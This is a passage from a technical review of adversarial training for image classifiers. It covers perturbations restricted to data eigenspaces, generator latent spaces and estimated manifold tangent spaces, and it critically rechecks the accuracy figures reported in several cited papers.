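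Suppose the subspace is the line through $(2,1)$ and the $\ell_\infty$ budget is 1. Clipping the perturbation $(2,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is off the line. Projecting that back onto the line gives $(1.2, 0.6)$, which is over budget. Further rounds of clipping and projecting give $(1.04, 0.52)$ and $(1.008, 0.504)$, which approach the nearest allowed point, $(1, 0.5)$, but each PGD step then needs an inner loop. In larger subspaces, the loop can also converge to an allowed point that is not the nearest one. Shrinking the whole perturbation until its largest coordinate fits takes less computation, but it leaves some of the budget for the other coordinates unused.

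Limits on pixel values cause a similar problem even in $\ell_2$. The image $x + U_y\Delta z$ can contain values below 0 or above 1, and clipping them moves the perturbation out of the subspace. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that the problem arises even without a subspace, because projecting onto an $\ell_2$ ball and then onto the pixel range gives an allowed perturbation but generally not the nearest one. Xiao and colleagues' formulation omits the pixel limits.

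### Attacks along high- and low-variance directions

The search in steps 3 to 5 can also be used to attack a trained network. Xiao and colleagues used it on a Wide-ResNet-28, a common image classifier, after ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to 12% under attacks restricted to the span of the top 500 eigenvectors, to 22% under attacks restricted to the span of the bottom 500, and to 5.27% under an unrestricted attack. They conclude that on-manifold perturbations do more damage than off-manifold ones.

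This comparison covers only the two ends of the spectrum. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds* (Li, Cheng and colleagues) measured the share of the loss gradient's squared length in the top principal components of the whole CIFAR-10 dataset. The top 300 components hold 96.85% of the images' variance but only 4.0% of the squared gradient in an ordinarily trained DenseNet and 5.6% in a Wide-ResNet. A random subspace of the same dimension would hold 9.8%. The next 500 components hold 23% in the DenseNet and 30% in the Wide-ResNet, compared with 16% for a random subspace of that size. On average per direction, these networks are therefore more sensitive to components of moderate variance than to the top 300.

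Attacks in the top eigenspace still succeed because ordinary networks are so fragile. The smallest perturbation that fooled Li and colleagues' Wide-ResNet had an average length of 0.113. The top 300 components contain 5.6% of the squared gradient, so to first order, an attacker confined to them needs perturbations about 4.2 times as long, or 0.48. Xiao and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.5. If their attacks used the same budget, we would expect a high success rate in the top eigenspace, even though little of the network's sensitivity lies there.

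Their two accuracy figures for an adversarially trained network are probably in the wrong order. They report an accuracy of 58.74% under attacks in the bottom 1,000 eigenvector directions and 66.43% under attacks in the top 1,000, which would make the bottom attack stronger, but they conclude in the same paragraph that the top attack is stronger. Li and colleagues' measurements support this reading. In a Wide-ResNet trained with TRADES, a variant of unrestricted adversarial training, the top 800 components held 67% of the squared gradient, which leaves at most 33% for the bottom 1,000.

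Swapping the numbers still leaves a problem, because both are lower than the 73.22% that the paper reports for the same network under unrestricted PGD. With equal budgets, no restricted attack can do more damage than the best unrestricted one. Either the budgets differed, the unrestricted search fell well short of the maximum, or one of the numbers is wrong.

### Training with different numbers of directions

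Xiao and colleagues then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with subspaces of different sizes. A subspace of 0 dimensions allows no perturbations, so the method reduces to ordinary training, while 3,072 dimensions give unrestricted adversarial training. Restricting perturbations to the top 100 eigenvectors gave the best clean accuracy, 96.17%. Restricted training gave no useful protection against unrestricted $\ell_2$ attacks with ten PGD steps. This is consistent with the Gaussian model, where eigenspace training leaves the classifier's weights outside the subspace unchanged.

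The size of the gain in clean accuracy depends on a baseline that looks wrong. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports that the Wide-ResNet has a clean accuracy of 92.14% after ordinary training and 95.71% after adversarial training. Unrestricted adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, as it does in the paper's CIFAR-100 experiment, where accuracy falls from 80.34% to 67.18%. The gain from the top 100 directions is 4.0 percentage points if the CIFAR-10 numbers are right, but only about 0.5 if they are swapped.

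The CIFAR-100 results are also inconsistent. The main text reports 43.92% robust accuracy for unrestricted training, but the appendix reports 24.60%, compared with 42.89% for training in the 3,000 directions of lowest variance. Leaving out the other 72 directions is unlikely to raise robust accuracy by 18 points, so the main text's figure is more plausible. If it is correct, including those 72 directions adds only about one point of robust accuracy against unrestricted attacks. These figures come from the 2022 version of the paper and are worth checking against the article by Xiao and colleagues in *Pattern Recognition*.

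Xiao and colleagues measured the trained networks' accuracy on clean images and under unrestricted attacks. They did not measure it under attacks inside the eigenspace, which would be the most direct test of the method because the networks were trained on such perturbations.

### Directions computed from the network

A trainer can also derive the subspace from the network. One option is to use the top eigenvectors of the gradient matrix that Dohmatob and colleagues study, which gives all images the same subspace. Johnson and Rim instead calculate a few directions for each image, with a method called the low-rank Householder expansion.

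The method rewrites the ReLU, the operation that replaces the negative entries of a vector $z$ with zeros. Let $|z|$ be the vector of absolute values. It is as long as $z$, so a reflection can turn one into the other:

$$|z| = (I - 2vv^\top)z, \qquad v = \frac{z-|z|}{\big\|z-|z|\big\|_2}.$$

This is a Householder reflection. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac12(z+|z|)$, it follows that

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = (I - vv^\top)z.$$

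For example, if $z = (1,-3,-4)$, then $v = (0,-0.6,-0.8)$. The part of $z$ along $v$ is $(0,-3,-4)$, and subtracting it leaves $(1,0,0)$. At any given input, a whole ReLU layer therefore only removes the component of $z$ along one direction.

Now take a network with $N$ affine layers, each of which multiplies by a matrix $W_j$ and adds an offset, with ReLUs between them. Substituting $I - v_jv_j^\top$ for each ReLU and multiplying out gives

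$$f(x) = F_0(x) + F_\sigma(x).$$

$F_0$ is the network with its ReLUs left out. $F_\sigma$ collects the other $2^{N-1}-1$ terms, each of which passes through at least one of the vectors $v_j$. The linear part of $F_\sigma$ has rank at most $N-1$, and it responds only to input directions in the span of

$$\psi_j = W_1^\top W_2^\top\cdots W_j^\top v_j, \qquad j = 1,\dots,N-1.$$

The expansion is exact at the input itself. At nearby inputs the vectors $v_j$ change, so it becomes an approximation.

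Johnson and Rim tested it on a small convolutional network for MNIST. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, can be written with ReLUs using the identity $\max(a,b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$. The rewritten network has seven ReLU layers and therefore seven directions $\psi_j$ per image, in a 784-dimensional input space.

Removing these seven directions cut attack success from 28.0% to 9.2%. The attacks came from AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with perturbations up to 10% of each image's length. The random subspace in the comparison also had seven dimensions, so it contained on average less than 1% of a perturbation's squared length. Removing it still lowered attack success by 2.6 percentage points, which suggests many of the attacks had only just crossed the decision boundary. Johnson and Rim did not repeat the test with the top seven principal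 components, which would have compared the two kinds of subspace directly.

The individual directions make poor attacks. Moving each image along each $\psi_j$ in turn, by up to 30% of the image's length, fooled the network on 7.79% of images, compared with 1.88% for random vectors. The most damaging perturbation can be a combination of several directions, and the $\psi_j$ do not depend on the image's label.

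### Replacing the inner search

In principle, the trainer could penalise the network's response to a step of length $\varepsilon$ along each of the input directions that $F_\sigma$ amplifies most. Finding those directions exactly would mean adding up all $2^{N-1}-1$ terms, so Johnson and Rim work with the network's output instead. At each ReLU layer they take the change that the ReLU makes, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j) - z_j$, and pass it through the remaining affine layers without any further ReLUs. This gives an output vector $\phi_j$. Training then minimises

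$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x)+\gamma\phi_j,\; p(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $p(x)$ is the network's own predicted probabilities, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and $\gamma$ is a random number between $-1$ and $1$.

This objective has no inner maximisation, and training never alters the input or computes a gradient with respect to it. The penalty does not depend on a perturbation budget or the true label. It reduces the network's response along the chosen directions whether or not they lead towards a wrong class, so it is a substitute for subspace-restricted training rather than an exact version of it.

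An epoch took 12.7 seconds, compared with 110.5 seconds for 40-step PGD training. The table compares accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbation budgets stated as a fraction of the image's length. Both PGD networks were trained with a relative budget of 0.075.

| Relative $\ell_2$ budget | Ordinary training | Householder penalty | 3-step PGD training | 40-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
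| 0 | 99.48% | 99.53% | 99.43% | 99.46% |
| 0.012 | 99.10% | 99.20% | 99.17% | 99.16% |
| 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.050 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
| 0.100 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

The penalty matched 40-step training at budgets up to 0.012, an absolute length of about 0.11, but this is weak evidence because perturbations that small barely harm the ordinary network. At 0.012, 40-step training improved on the ordinary network by only six images in 10,000. Johnson and Rim also picked their network from 25 random starts by validation accuracy, so differences of a few images mean little.

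The results at larger budgets are more informative, even though 40-step training does better there. At a budget of 0.100, the penalty achieved about three quarters of the improvement from 40-step training, using about a ninth of the computation. The penalty did less well against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, keeping 70.05% accuracy at a budget of 0.1, compared with 88.67% for 40-step training.

The improvement does not seem to come from hiding the gradients that attacks need. At a relative budget of 0.075, accuracy was 94.94% under attacks calculated on the defended network and 98.47% under attacks copied from the ordinary network. If the defence had only hidden its gradients, the copied attacks would probably have lowered accuracy more.

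### Variance and sensitivity

In ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the directions in which the data vary most overlap little with those to which the network is most sensitive. Unrestricted adversarial training increases this overlap. Li and colleagues found that the top 300 components contained 42% of the squared gradient for a DenseNet trained with TRADES and 45% for a Wide-ResNet.

They also compared eight ImageNet networks. The square root of the gradient share in the top 400 components predicted the average smallest perturbation well, with an $R^2$ of 0.94, slightly better than gradient length did. With 6,351 components, $R^2$ fell to 0.32. The sample is small, and the two networks with large-scale adversarial training had by far the highest shares and the largest perturbations. However, *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* found that deliberately aligning gradients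 with selected principal directions improves robustness to gradient-based attacks, which supports a causal link.

In contrast, *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) found that the hyperplanes at which a network's units switch on or off aligned more closely with the principal components after ordinary training than after adversarial training. It used MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images. The findings can both be right, because a unit's hyperplane is not the same as the gradient of the loss, but the pattern on CIFAR-10 may not hold for every dataset or measure of sensitivity.

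Li and colleagues used their finding to design a defence that is almost the reverse of eigenspace training. They project every training image onto the top 300 components, which removes the low-variance features. A second version also adds strong random noise along the next ten components, so that the network learns to ignore them. Neither version changes the test images. The table shows their results for the Wide-ResNet. The last column is a first-order estimate, calculated here as the average perturbation divided by the square root of the gradient share.

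| Training | Clean accuracy | Squared gradient in top 300 | Smallest perturbation, unrestricted | Estimate for attacker confined to top 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.92% | 5.6% | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| Projected images | 86.25% | 66.7% | 0.308 | 0.38 |
| Projected images and noise | 80.91% | 84.3% | 0.320 | 0.35 |
| TRADES | 80.63% | 44.6% | 0.725 | 1.09 |

Projection and noise nearly triple the distance that an unrestricted attacker has to move, but the estimates suggest that they do not protect against attacks inside the subspace and may even make the model more vulnerable to them. TRADES increases the distance for both kinds of attack. The estimates are rough because they combine averages over many images and ignore curvature, but Li and colleagues also suggest that their approach does not address robustness within the manifold. Eigenspace training has the opposite limitation,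 because its attacks never test the directions that projection and noise protect.

A network's sensitive directions also change during training, while a data subspace stays fixed. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the share of the gradient in the top components was highest after the first epoch, then fell as the networks learned finer features. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* also describes low-variance features as slow to learn. Eigenspace training restricts perturbations to the same directions throughout, even as the network comes to rely on others, whereas Johnson and Rim recalculate their directions at every update.

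## Training against perturbations along a curved data manifold

On a curved manifold, the directions the attacker can use change from image to image, so a fixed eigenspace no longer describes them. Researchers have dealt with this by using a generative model to define the manifold, by estimating a tangent space at each training image, or by letting the attacker leave the manifold but penalizing the distance from it.

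### Searching a generator's latent space

A generator $G$ turns a short code $z$ into an image. If its outputs cover the data manifold, the attacker can stay on the manifold by changing only the code:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\Delta z\|\le\eta} L\big(\theta,\, G(z+\Delta z),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $z$ is the code whose output best matches the image $x$, and $\eta$ limits the size of the perturbation in latent space. PGD works as it did in eigenspace training, except that the attacker decodes the updated code after each step and uses $J^\top$ in place of $U^\top$. $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the code. Unlike $U$, it stretches some directions more than others, as $W$ did in probabilistic PCA, and the stretching varies between images.

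Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. They trained StyleGAN, an image generator, on 69,480 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes. For each photograph, they searched for the input code that reproduced it most closely, then replaced the photograph with the generator's version. Every image in the dataset is therefore an output of the generator with a known code.

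Their method, dual manifold adversarial training, adds a latent attack and an ordinary pixel attack:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(\theta, G(z)+\delta, y\big) + \max_{\|\Delta z\|_\infty\le\eta} L\big(\theta, G(z+\Delta z), y\big)\Big].$$

Each iteration runs five PGD steps in pixel space and five in latent space, then updates the network on both altered images. The pixel budget was 4/255 and the latent budget was 0.02.

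This objective never combines the two perturbations in one image. For a linear classifier and a linear generator, the reductions in margin from the two attacks add up. If each lowers a margin of 2 by 1.5, neither flips the label alone, but together they lower the margin to −1 and flip it. *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (Lau, Liu and colleagues, 2021) instead trains against the combination, $G(G^{-1}(x)+\Delta z)+\delta$, and updates $\Delta z$ and $\delta$ together at each step.

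Their generator is a normalising flow, a network that can be run backwards, so every image has an exact code. They present this as guaranteeing that the data lie on the manifold. But an invertible flow needs as many latent dimensions as there are pixel values, so its "manifold" is the whole input space. The attacker can therefore move in any direction, though the latent budget still limits how far it can move in each one.

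Lau and colleagues also object that dual training uses generator outputs for both training and testing, whereas real test images lie off the generator's manifold. This objection is only partly fair, because Lin and colleagues also tested their networks on natural photographs. On generated images, dual training gave 10% higher accuracy than ordinary adversarial training when both networks were tested on fog and $\ell_2$ attacks they had not seen in training. Lin and colleagues found similar gains on the photographs.

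### Searching over pairs of codes

A generator can also serve as a filter. The defender finds the image closest to the input that the generator can produce, and classifies that image instead. This method, used by a defence called DefenseGAN, is the curved version of the projected classifier $f(Px)$. DefenseGAN's designers claimed 96% accuracy under attack on MNIST, but an earlier attack reduced this to 55%.

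*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) reduced it to 3% within the same perturbation budget. The attack searches for a code whose image is close to the original but fools the classifier. It averages over random noise so that the result still works despite the filter's randomness. As in the flat case, projection removes only the off-manifold part of an attack, and the classifier was not robust to the rest.

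They then turned a more general version of the attack into a training method. Their attacker does not start from a training image. It looks for any two codes that give similar images but different classifier outputs:

$$\min_\theta\; \mu \sup_{\|G(z)-G(z')\|_2\le 2\rho+2\varepsilon} L\big(C_\theta(G(z)),\, C_\theta(G(z'))\big) + (1-\mu)\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L\big(y_i,\, C_\theta(x_i)\big).$$

Here $C_\theta$ is the classifier, $\rho$ is the largest distance from a real image to the generator's nearest output, and $\mu$ sets the balance between the two terms. The limit $2\rho+2\varepsilon$ comes from the triangle inequality. A real image $x$ lies within $\rho$ of some output $G(z)$. If an attacker moves $x$ by $\varepsilon$ to $x'$, then $x'$ is within $\rho+\varepsilon$ of $G(z)$, and therefore also within $\rho+\varepsilon$ of its own nearest output $G(z')$. The two outputs are therefore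 at most $2\rho+2\varepsilon$ apart.

Jalal and colleagues conclude that protecting all such pairs of outputs protects real images too. This does not follow for an arbitrary classifier, because the inequality limits the distance between images, not the difference between the classifier's answers. In the earlier three-weight example, suppose the generator produces exactly the plane that contains the data. All generated points then have the same third coordinate, so the pair search cannot detect a third weight of 40, even though that weight lets an unrestricted attacker flip the label with a perturbation of length 0.05. The argument does work for a classifier that first replaces its input with the nearest generated image.

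With a continuous generator, no useful classifier can give the same label to both members of every allowed pair. Any two codes can be joined by a path of steps small enough for each to be an allowed pair, so such a classifier would give every generated image the same label. Ideally, the classifier gives different labels only to pairs of images that lie between the classes and look like neither. Jalal and colleagues recognise a related problem with poor generators, which need a large $\rho$ that makes the attacker too strong and the classifier too defensive.

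The pair search nevertheless did well on MNIST when combined with ordinary adversarial training, which supplies the off-manifold perturbations it lacks. Under attacks with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5, the resulting network's accuracy on the original test images was 96.26%, compared with 91.88% for TRADES. This is evidence that latent attacks are a useful addition to pixel attacks, but not that they can replace them.

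### Robustness to one attack does not carry over to the other

Xiao and colleagues compared the approaches directly by training networks on unaltered images, images altered by pixel PGD, images altered by latent PGD, and both kinds of altered image. Their generators for MNIST and the two CIFAR datasets were variational autoencoders that take the class label as an extra input. Their ImageNet results are Lin and colleagues' results on the ten-class generated dataset, not on the full ImageNet.

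| Dataset | Training | No attack | Pixel PGD | Latent PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| | Pixel | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| | Latent | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| | Joint | 98.45% | 95.70% | 96.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| | Pixel | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| | Latent | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| | Joint | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |
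| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 67.26% | 7.31% | 0.34% |
| | Pixel | 50.85% | 27.27% | 4.18% |
| | Latent | 45.21% | 1.21% | 10.75% |
| | Joint | 48.34% | 25.55% | 10.12% |
| Ten-class ImageNet | Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| | Pixel | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| | Latent | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| | Joint | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Xiao and colleagues report 0.03% for the latent-trained ImageNet network under pixel PGD, but the correct figure is 0.25%. In Lin and colleagues' paper, 0.03% is the figure for a different network, trained with a one-step latent attack. The correction does not affect the conclusion.

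On all four datasets, latent training gives essentially no protection against pixel attacks. On MNIST and the CIFAR datasets, the latent-trained network does slightly worse against them than the ordinary one. Pixel training improves performance against latent attacks by four to seven percentage points.

Joint training gives most of both kinds of protection. On MNIST, it comes within a percentage point of each network trained on a single attack, when both are tested against that attack. But on ten-class ImageNet, it does seven points worse against latent attacks than latent training alone. It needs two inner searches per update, so it takes roughly twice as much computation as training on either attack alone.

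### Unequal budgets and imperfect generators

Xiao and colleagues also conclude from these results that latent attacks succeed more often than pixel attacks, but the table does not support this in general. Against ordinary networks, the latent attack is more effective on the CIFAR datasets, while the pixel attack is more effective on MNIST and slightly more effective on the ten-class ImageNet set.

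Comparing the last two columns means little because their budgets have different units. On MNIST, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 or move the latent code by up to 1. On CIFAR-10, the budgets were 8/255 and 0.1. A latent budget is meaningful only for a particular generator, since multiplying every code by ten and adjusting the generator to match would leave its images unchanged but turn a budget of 0.1 into 1.

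Xiao and colleagues chose the latent budgets by looking at the quality of the decoded images, and they acknowledge that latent perturbations can move an image far. Finding out which directions are more dangerous requires comparing attacks that move the image equal distances. Their eigenspace experiments do this, at least in principle, since both attackers have $\ell_2$ budgets in pixel space.

Accuracies within a column can be compared without knowing what a latent budget of 1 corresponds to in pixels, because each column applies one kind of attack, with one budget, to networks that differ only in their training. Under latent attack, for example, MNIST accuracy rises from 15.53% with pixel training to 96.78% with latent training.

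The generator can distort even these comparisons, because a latent attack replaces the image with a decoded version before perturbing it, and some of the damage may come from the decoding. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder blurs images, so the ordinary network's 3.41% may partly reflect its failure on blurred images, and the gain from latent training may partly come from having seen such images before. The baseline needed to check this, accuracy on decoded but unperturbed images, is again missing.

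The unattacked images in Lin and colleagues' dataset are already generator outputs, so the whole fall in accuracy from 74.72% to 0.26% comes from the attack. The ten-class ImageNet rows are therefore the table's most reliable evidence that on-manifold perturbations can fool an ordinary network, even though the images are not real photographs.

A decoder can also change an image's true class. Xiao and colleagues give theirs the correct label to prevent this, but the decoder can then make images easier to classify, for example by redrawing an untidy 4 as a neater one. On MNIST, the latent-trained network classified 98.63% of the original images correctly and 99.66% after a one-step latent attack. An attack that only made images harder to classify could not raise accuracy, so the decoded images must contain some information about the label that the originals lack. The 96.78% accuracy under the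 stronger latent attack is therefore probably too high as well.

Finally, the attacks were fairly weak. On CIFAR-10, the latent-trained network kept 40.18% accuracy under the one-step latent attack but 26.66% under latent PGD, and more steps or restarts might lower this further. Lin and colleagues' evaluation is stronger because they trained with five steps but tested with 50. Their latent-trained network kept 21.68% accuracy under a one-step pixel attack but only 0.25% under PGD, so the one-step test alone would have been misleading. Stronger latent attacks need no new theory because $f(G(z))$ is a differentiable classifier whose input is the code $z$.

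### Estimating the tangent space

A trainer can avoid decoding every perturbed image by estimating the manifold's tangent space and working with pixels. Mahler, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent*, do this with kernel methods, which infer the shape of the manifold from distances between training images. Their attack repeats five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
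2. Estimate the directions tangent to the manifold there.
3. Project the gradient onto those directions and take a step.
4. Map the result back to the manifold.
5. Stop if the network misclassifies the new image.

Step 4 corrects for curvature. It treats each pixel value as a function on the manifold, approximates that function using a few smooth functions fitted to the training images, and evaluates the approximation at the new point. In practice this returns roughly the nearest point on the manifold. The attack doesn't limit perturbations to an $\varepsilon$-ball, and relies on the manifold of the original class to preserve the label.

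Mahler and colleagues tested it on computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of vehicle, viewed from 360 compass directions and 45 downward angles. The images of one vehicle form a two-dimensional manifold, and the attack can output the camera angles of each image it finds. Starting from a view of a pickup truck at a downward angle of 30°, the attack reached a misclassified view at 39.4°. The classifier was trained only on angles from 10° to 30°, so this is also clearly a failure of extrapolation.

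Mahler and colleagues had fitted the manifold to views outside the classifier's training set, so they say that such examples would not be valid for adversarial training. To avoid this problem, they ran a second experiment with the manifold fitted only to views within the training range. The attack still found images of a luxury SUV, with a reflection on its side, that the network misclassified as a box truck. Both experiments demonstrate an attack, but neither tests whether training on the resulting images makes a network more robust.

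Mahler and colleagues also found that projecting the gradient onto the tangent plane shortened it by several orders of magnitude. With 49,152 pixel values, projecting it onto a random plane would leave about 1/157 of its length on average, so the network's gradient seems to be closer to perpendicular to the tangent plane than chance would predict. The method needs far denser data than most collections provide, and they note that real images of one class usually lack such continuously varying parameters.

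### Choosing which images to perturb

*Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (Yi, Lai and Li, 2026) uses the tangent space only to decide which images to perturb. Its method, TART, leaves the attacker unrestricted.

Before training, they fit an autoencoder to the data and encode each image. They vary one latent coordinate at a time, decode the results, and take the first principal component of the decoded images as a tangent direction. These directions form the columns of a matrix $A$. For an adversarial image $x^*$ made with ordinary PGD, the tangential component is

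$$T(x^*) = \big\|A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top(x^*-x)\big\|_2 .$$

Within each batch, images whose tangential component is at or above the median get the full perturbation budget, and the others get zero. The trainer therefore uses the adversarial version of about half the images and the original version of the rest, so no image needs a second attack. Storing the tangent spaces in advance keeps training time to 1.24 times that of standard adversarial training. Storing them also rules out random crops and flips, because each stored tangent space fits only one version of an image.

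TART is based on the idea that perturbations with a large off-manifold part distort the decision boundary and lower clean accuracy. In an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, PGD perturbations made an average angle of 74° with the estimated tangent space. At that angle, only about 8% of a perturbation's squared length is tangential, so the perturbations that TART keeps are still mostly off-manifold.

| Dataset | Training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
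|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard adversarial | 81.53% | 37.06% | 35.89% |
| | TART | 83.47% | 37.72% | 36.58% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Standard adversarial | 49.94% | 26.50% | 25.34% |
| | TART | 53.19% | 26.56% | 25.11% |

TART raised clean accuracy by two to three percentage points and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. But it also trains on many unaltered images, which could raise clean accuracy whether or not the tangent spaces help. Perturbing a random half of each batch would separate these explanations. Yi and colleagues came closest to this control in an experiment on points from a hemisphere placed in a space of up to 400 dimensions, where the tangent space is known exactly. They compared TART with a reversed version that perturbed the points with the smallest tangential components. TART had higher average clean and robust accuracy in every setting. With 100 dimensions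 and four classes, it reached 95.3% clean and 63.1% robust accuracy, compared with 91.9% and 57.5% for the reversed version.

This supports the selection rule when the tangent space is known. The evidence is weaker for photographs because the tangent space comes from an autoencoder and the baseline's accuracy is low. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 years earlier, though the baseline's lack of random crops and flips may account for much of the difference.

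### Charging the attacker for leaving the manifold

A penalty allows any perturbation in the norm ball but lowers the attacker's objective for those that leave the manifold. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* applies this idea to datasets where some classes have far fewer images than others. The few images in a rare class give little evidence of where its manifold ends, so an unrestricted attacker can easily push those images into regions without data.

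The method, MCAT, measures departure from the manifold in the network's features instead of its pixels. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features that the last layer receives, and let $G_y$ be a small generator that produces features of class $y$. The squared distance from features $u$ to the manifold of that class is

$$D_y(u) = \min_z \|u - G_y(z)\|_2^2 ,$$

and the attacker maximises the loss minus $\lambda$ times this distance. Each step of the search is

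$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\nabla_x\big[L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y) - \lambda D_y\big(\phi(x+\delta_t)\big)\big]\Big).$$

Because the attack uses a penalty, its projection step is ordinary clipping, which avoids the difficulty of projecting onto the intersection of an $\ell_\infty$ ball and a subspace. With $\lambda = 0$ the penalty does not restrict the attacker, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps the perturbed image closer to the manifold. Computing the distance to the manifold requires a short search over $z$, which starts from the code last found for the same image. A separate term in the training objective pushes the angles between the classifier's weight vectors for different classes towards being equal.

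The generators may not describe a manifold. According to the paper, each one minimises the average squared distance between $G_y(z)$ and the features of a training image, with $z$ drawn at random. If $z$ and the image are independent, as the formula implies, the best generator returns the average features of its class for every $z$. The penalty would then be the squared distance from that average. This could still be a useful regulariser, but it would pull perturbed images towards a single point instead of keeping them on a surface.

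In the experiments, the most common class had 100 times as many examples as the least common. Under AutoAttack, MCAT had 55.1% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 version, compared with 45.2% for standard adversarial training and 52.6% for the best competing method. On the CIFAR-100 version, its accuracy was 34.6%, compared with 24.6% and 31.5% respectively. The next table gives CIFAR-100 results for MCAT's separate components.

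| Version | No attack | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 56.1% | 25.9% | 12.1% |
| Manifold penalty | 56.3% | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| Equal angles | 56.5% | 28.6% | 14.9% |
| Full method | 62.3% | 34.6% | 20.0% |

The penalty alone adds 1.7 percentage points of robust accuracy overall and 3.7 in rare classes. The full method adds 8.7 overall, about twice the sum of the two components' separate gains. It also raises clean accuracy by 6.2 points, although neither component alone adds more than 0.4. The paper also lists the penalised attack search as part of the full method, which may explain some of the difference.

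Because AutoAttack is unrestricted, these gains show that a mild preference for on-manifold perturbations is compatible with ordinary robustness, but not that a strict restriction would be. The paper states a theorem that the worst-case loss over the whole norm ball exceeds the MCAT objective by at most a term of order $1/\lambda$. This bound does not hold for every classifier. If it did, a very large $\lambda$ would give full protection, but for the three-weight classifier, with its inputs serving as features, the penalised attacker stays in the data plane as $\lambda$ grows and leaves a margin of 0.5, while the unrestricted attacker still reduces the margin to −18.1. The paper's abstract makes a narrower claim, about risk in regions where data are common.

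### Diffusion models and later tests

Newer work often represents the manifold with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Removing noise also offers a way to return to the manifold. *Denoising as Projection* (2026) proves that, for points close enough to a smooth manifold, the distance between the denoised point and the true projection is at most

$$C\,\sigma\,|\ln\sigma| ,$$

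where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $C$ is a constant. Reducing $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes this bound five times smaller. A denoiser could therefore replace step 4 of Mahler and colleagues' attack without requiring a dense grid of views. The bound concerns optimisation under constraints, however, and a trained denoiser adds errors of its own.

Diffusion models also provide better latent spaces than the small autoencoders in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches for perturbations in the latent space of a diffusion model's pretrained autoencoder. The decoder confines the changes to smooth patterns that extend across the image, and the perturbations transfer well to networks the attacker did not use to find them. This fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that latent perturbations lie mainly along the top eigenvectors, since smooth patterns account for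 most of the variance in natural images.

A recent example comes from the detection of AI-generated images. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) perturbs the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, runs the full generation process, and trains a detector on the images that fool it. This training improved the detector's generalisation more than training on pixel attacks, which also helped. The perturbations cannot change the correct label, because every image the diffusion model produces is AI-generated. The comparison measured generalisation, as Stutz and colleagues had done for ordinary classifiers, but did not measure accuracy under attack.

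Testing has also improved, since Yi and colleagues and the MCAT paper both use AutoAttack, whereas older latent-space comparisons relied on PGD and similar gradient attacks. AutoAttack searches the pixel norm ball, so it measures unrestricted robustness more reliably but does not test how well a network withstands large, realistic changes made through a generator. Results from Xiao and colleagues and from Lin and colleagues show that a network can do well on one of these tests and fail the other, so a modern evaluation needs both AutoAttack and a strong latent attack.

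## Why directions outside the data subspace stay vulnerable

If every training input lies in the data subspace, a network learns nothing about inputs outside it. In a fully connected network, gradient descent doesn't change the component of the first-layer weights orthogonal to the subspace. This component keeps its random initial values, which makes the network vulnerable to perturbations outside the subspace.

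### First-layer weights that never change

Let $W$ be the matrix of first-layer weights. The network uses an input $x$ only through the product $Wx$, so by the chain rule the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is

$$\nabla_W L = s\,x^\top,$$

where $s$ holds the derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of $Wx$. Each row of this gradient is a multiple of $x$. If $x$ lies in the subspace, so does every change to a neuron's weights, and the part of those weights at right angles to the subspace keeps its initial value.

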